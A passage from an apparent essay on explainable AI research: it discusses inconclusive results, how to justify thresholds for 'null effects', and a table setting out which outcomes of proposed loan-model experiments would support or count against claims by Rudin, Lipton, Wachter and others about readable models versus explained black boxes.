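A study can also be inconclusive. Baer and colleagues had decided that a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy would matter. When the highlighting went from fully correct to 85 per cent correct, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so they could neither establish a drop nor rule out one of 10 points. They could rule out a 10-point drop when the highlighting went from 70 to 55 per cent correct.

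The limits of half a question are only a reasonable guess until someone justifies them with data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain research, where patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. A change of 9 millimetres counts as the smallest that matters, because that is when patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". A pilot of the loan study could similarly ask people to plan how a refused applicant could get a loan, then check how much higher the successful planners scored on the quiz.

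### What each side should expect

In the table below, one group is "ahead" of another if the whole 95 per cent interval for the difference is above half a question. Two groups are "level" if the whole 90 per cent interval is within half a question of zero.

| Claim | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin: a readable model informs people better than an explained black box | In the two-model study, people who see the whole readable model are ahead, most clearly where the explanations are inaccurate | The two groups are level, or people with the explained black box are ahead |
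| Lipton: size can cancel the benefit of transparency | In the same-model study, the whole model's advantage over single-decision explanations is smaller with twelve facts than with three | The advantage is just as large with twelve facts |
| Wachter and colleagues: counterfactuals serve the affected person | On questions about their own refusal, people with single-decision explanations are level with people who have the formula | People with the formula are ahead on these questions |
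| Hatherley and colleagues: post-hoc explanations give functional understanding | People with the explained black box are ahead of people who see only its outputs | The two groups are level |
| Bell and colleagues: readable models are no easier to understand than black boxes | People with the whole readable model are level with people who have the explained black box | Either group is ahead |

Rudin's claim is about real black boxes, so the same-model study can't refute it. But if explaining single decisions made by a three-fact formula worked as well as showing people the formula, even on questions about the whole model, any advantage in the two-model study would probably come from a simpler model or more accurate explanations, not from seeing the whole model. A bank could then use a readable model and send customers only the reasons for the decisions about them without leaving them less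 informed.

The group with both displays tests information overload more directly. These people have everything the other groups have, so if they scored lower than people with only the formula, the extra material must have hindered them.

People with the formula might also do better only while they can see it. This would matter little to an applicant who can keep a letter from the bank, but a loan officer judging forty scores a day may not have time to look up the formula. Or people with the formula might predict the model best but miss more of its mistakes, as people who saw the weights did in the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. An applicant would then be better off with the formula, but a bank might do better to hide it from the staff who check the model's decisions until they have formed their own view.
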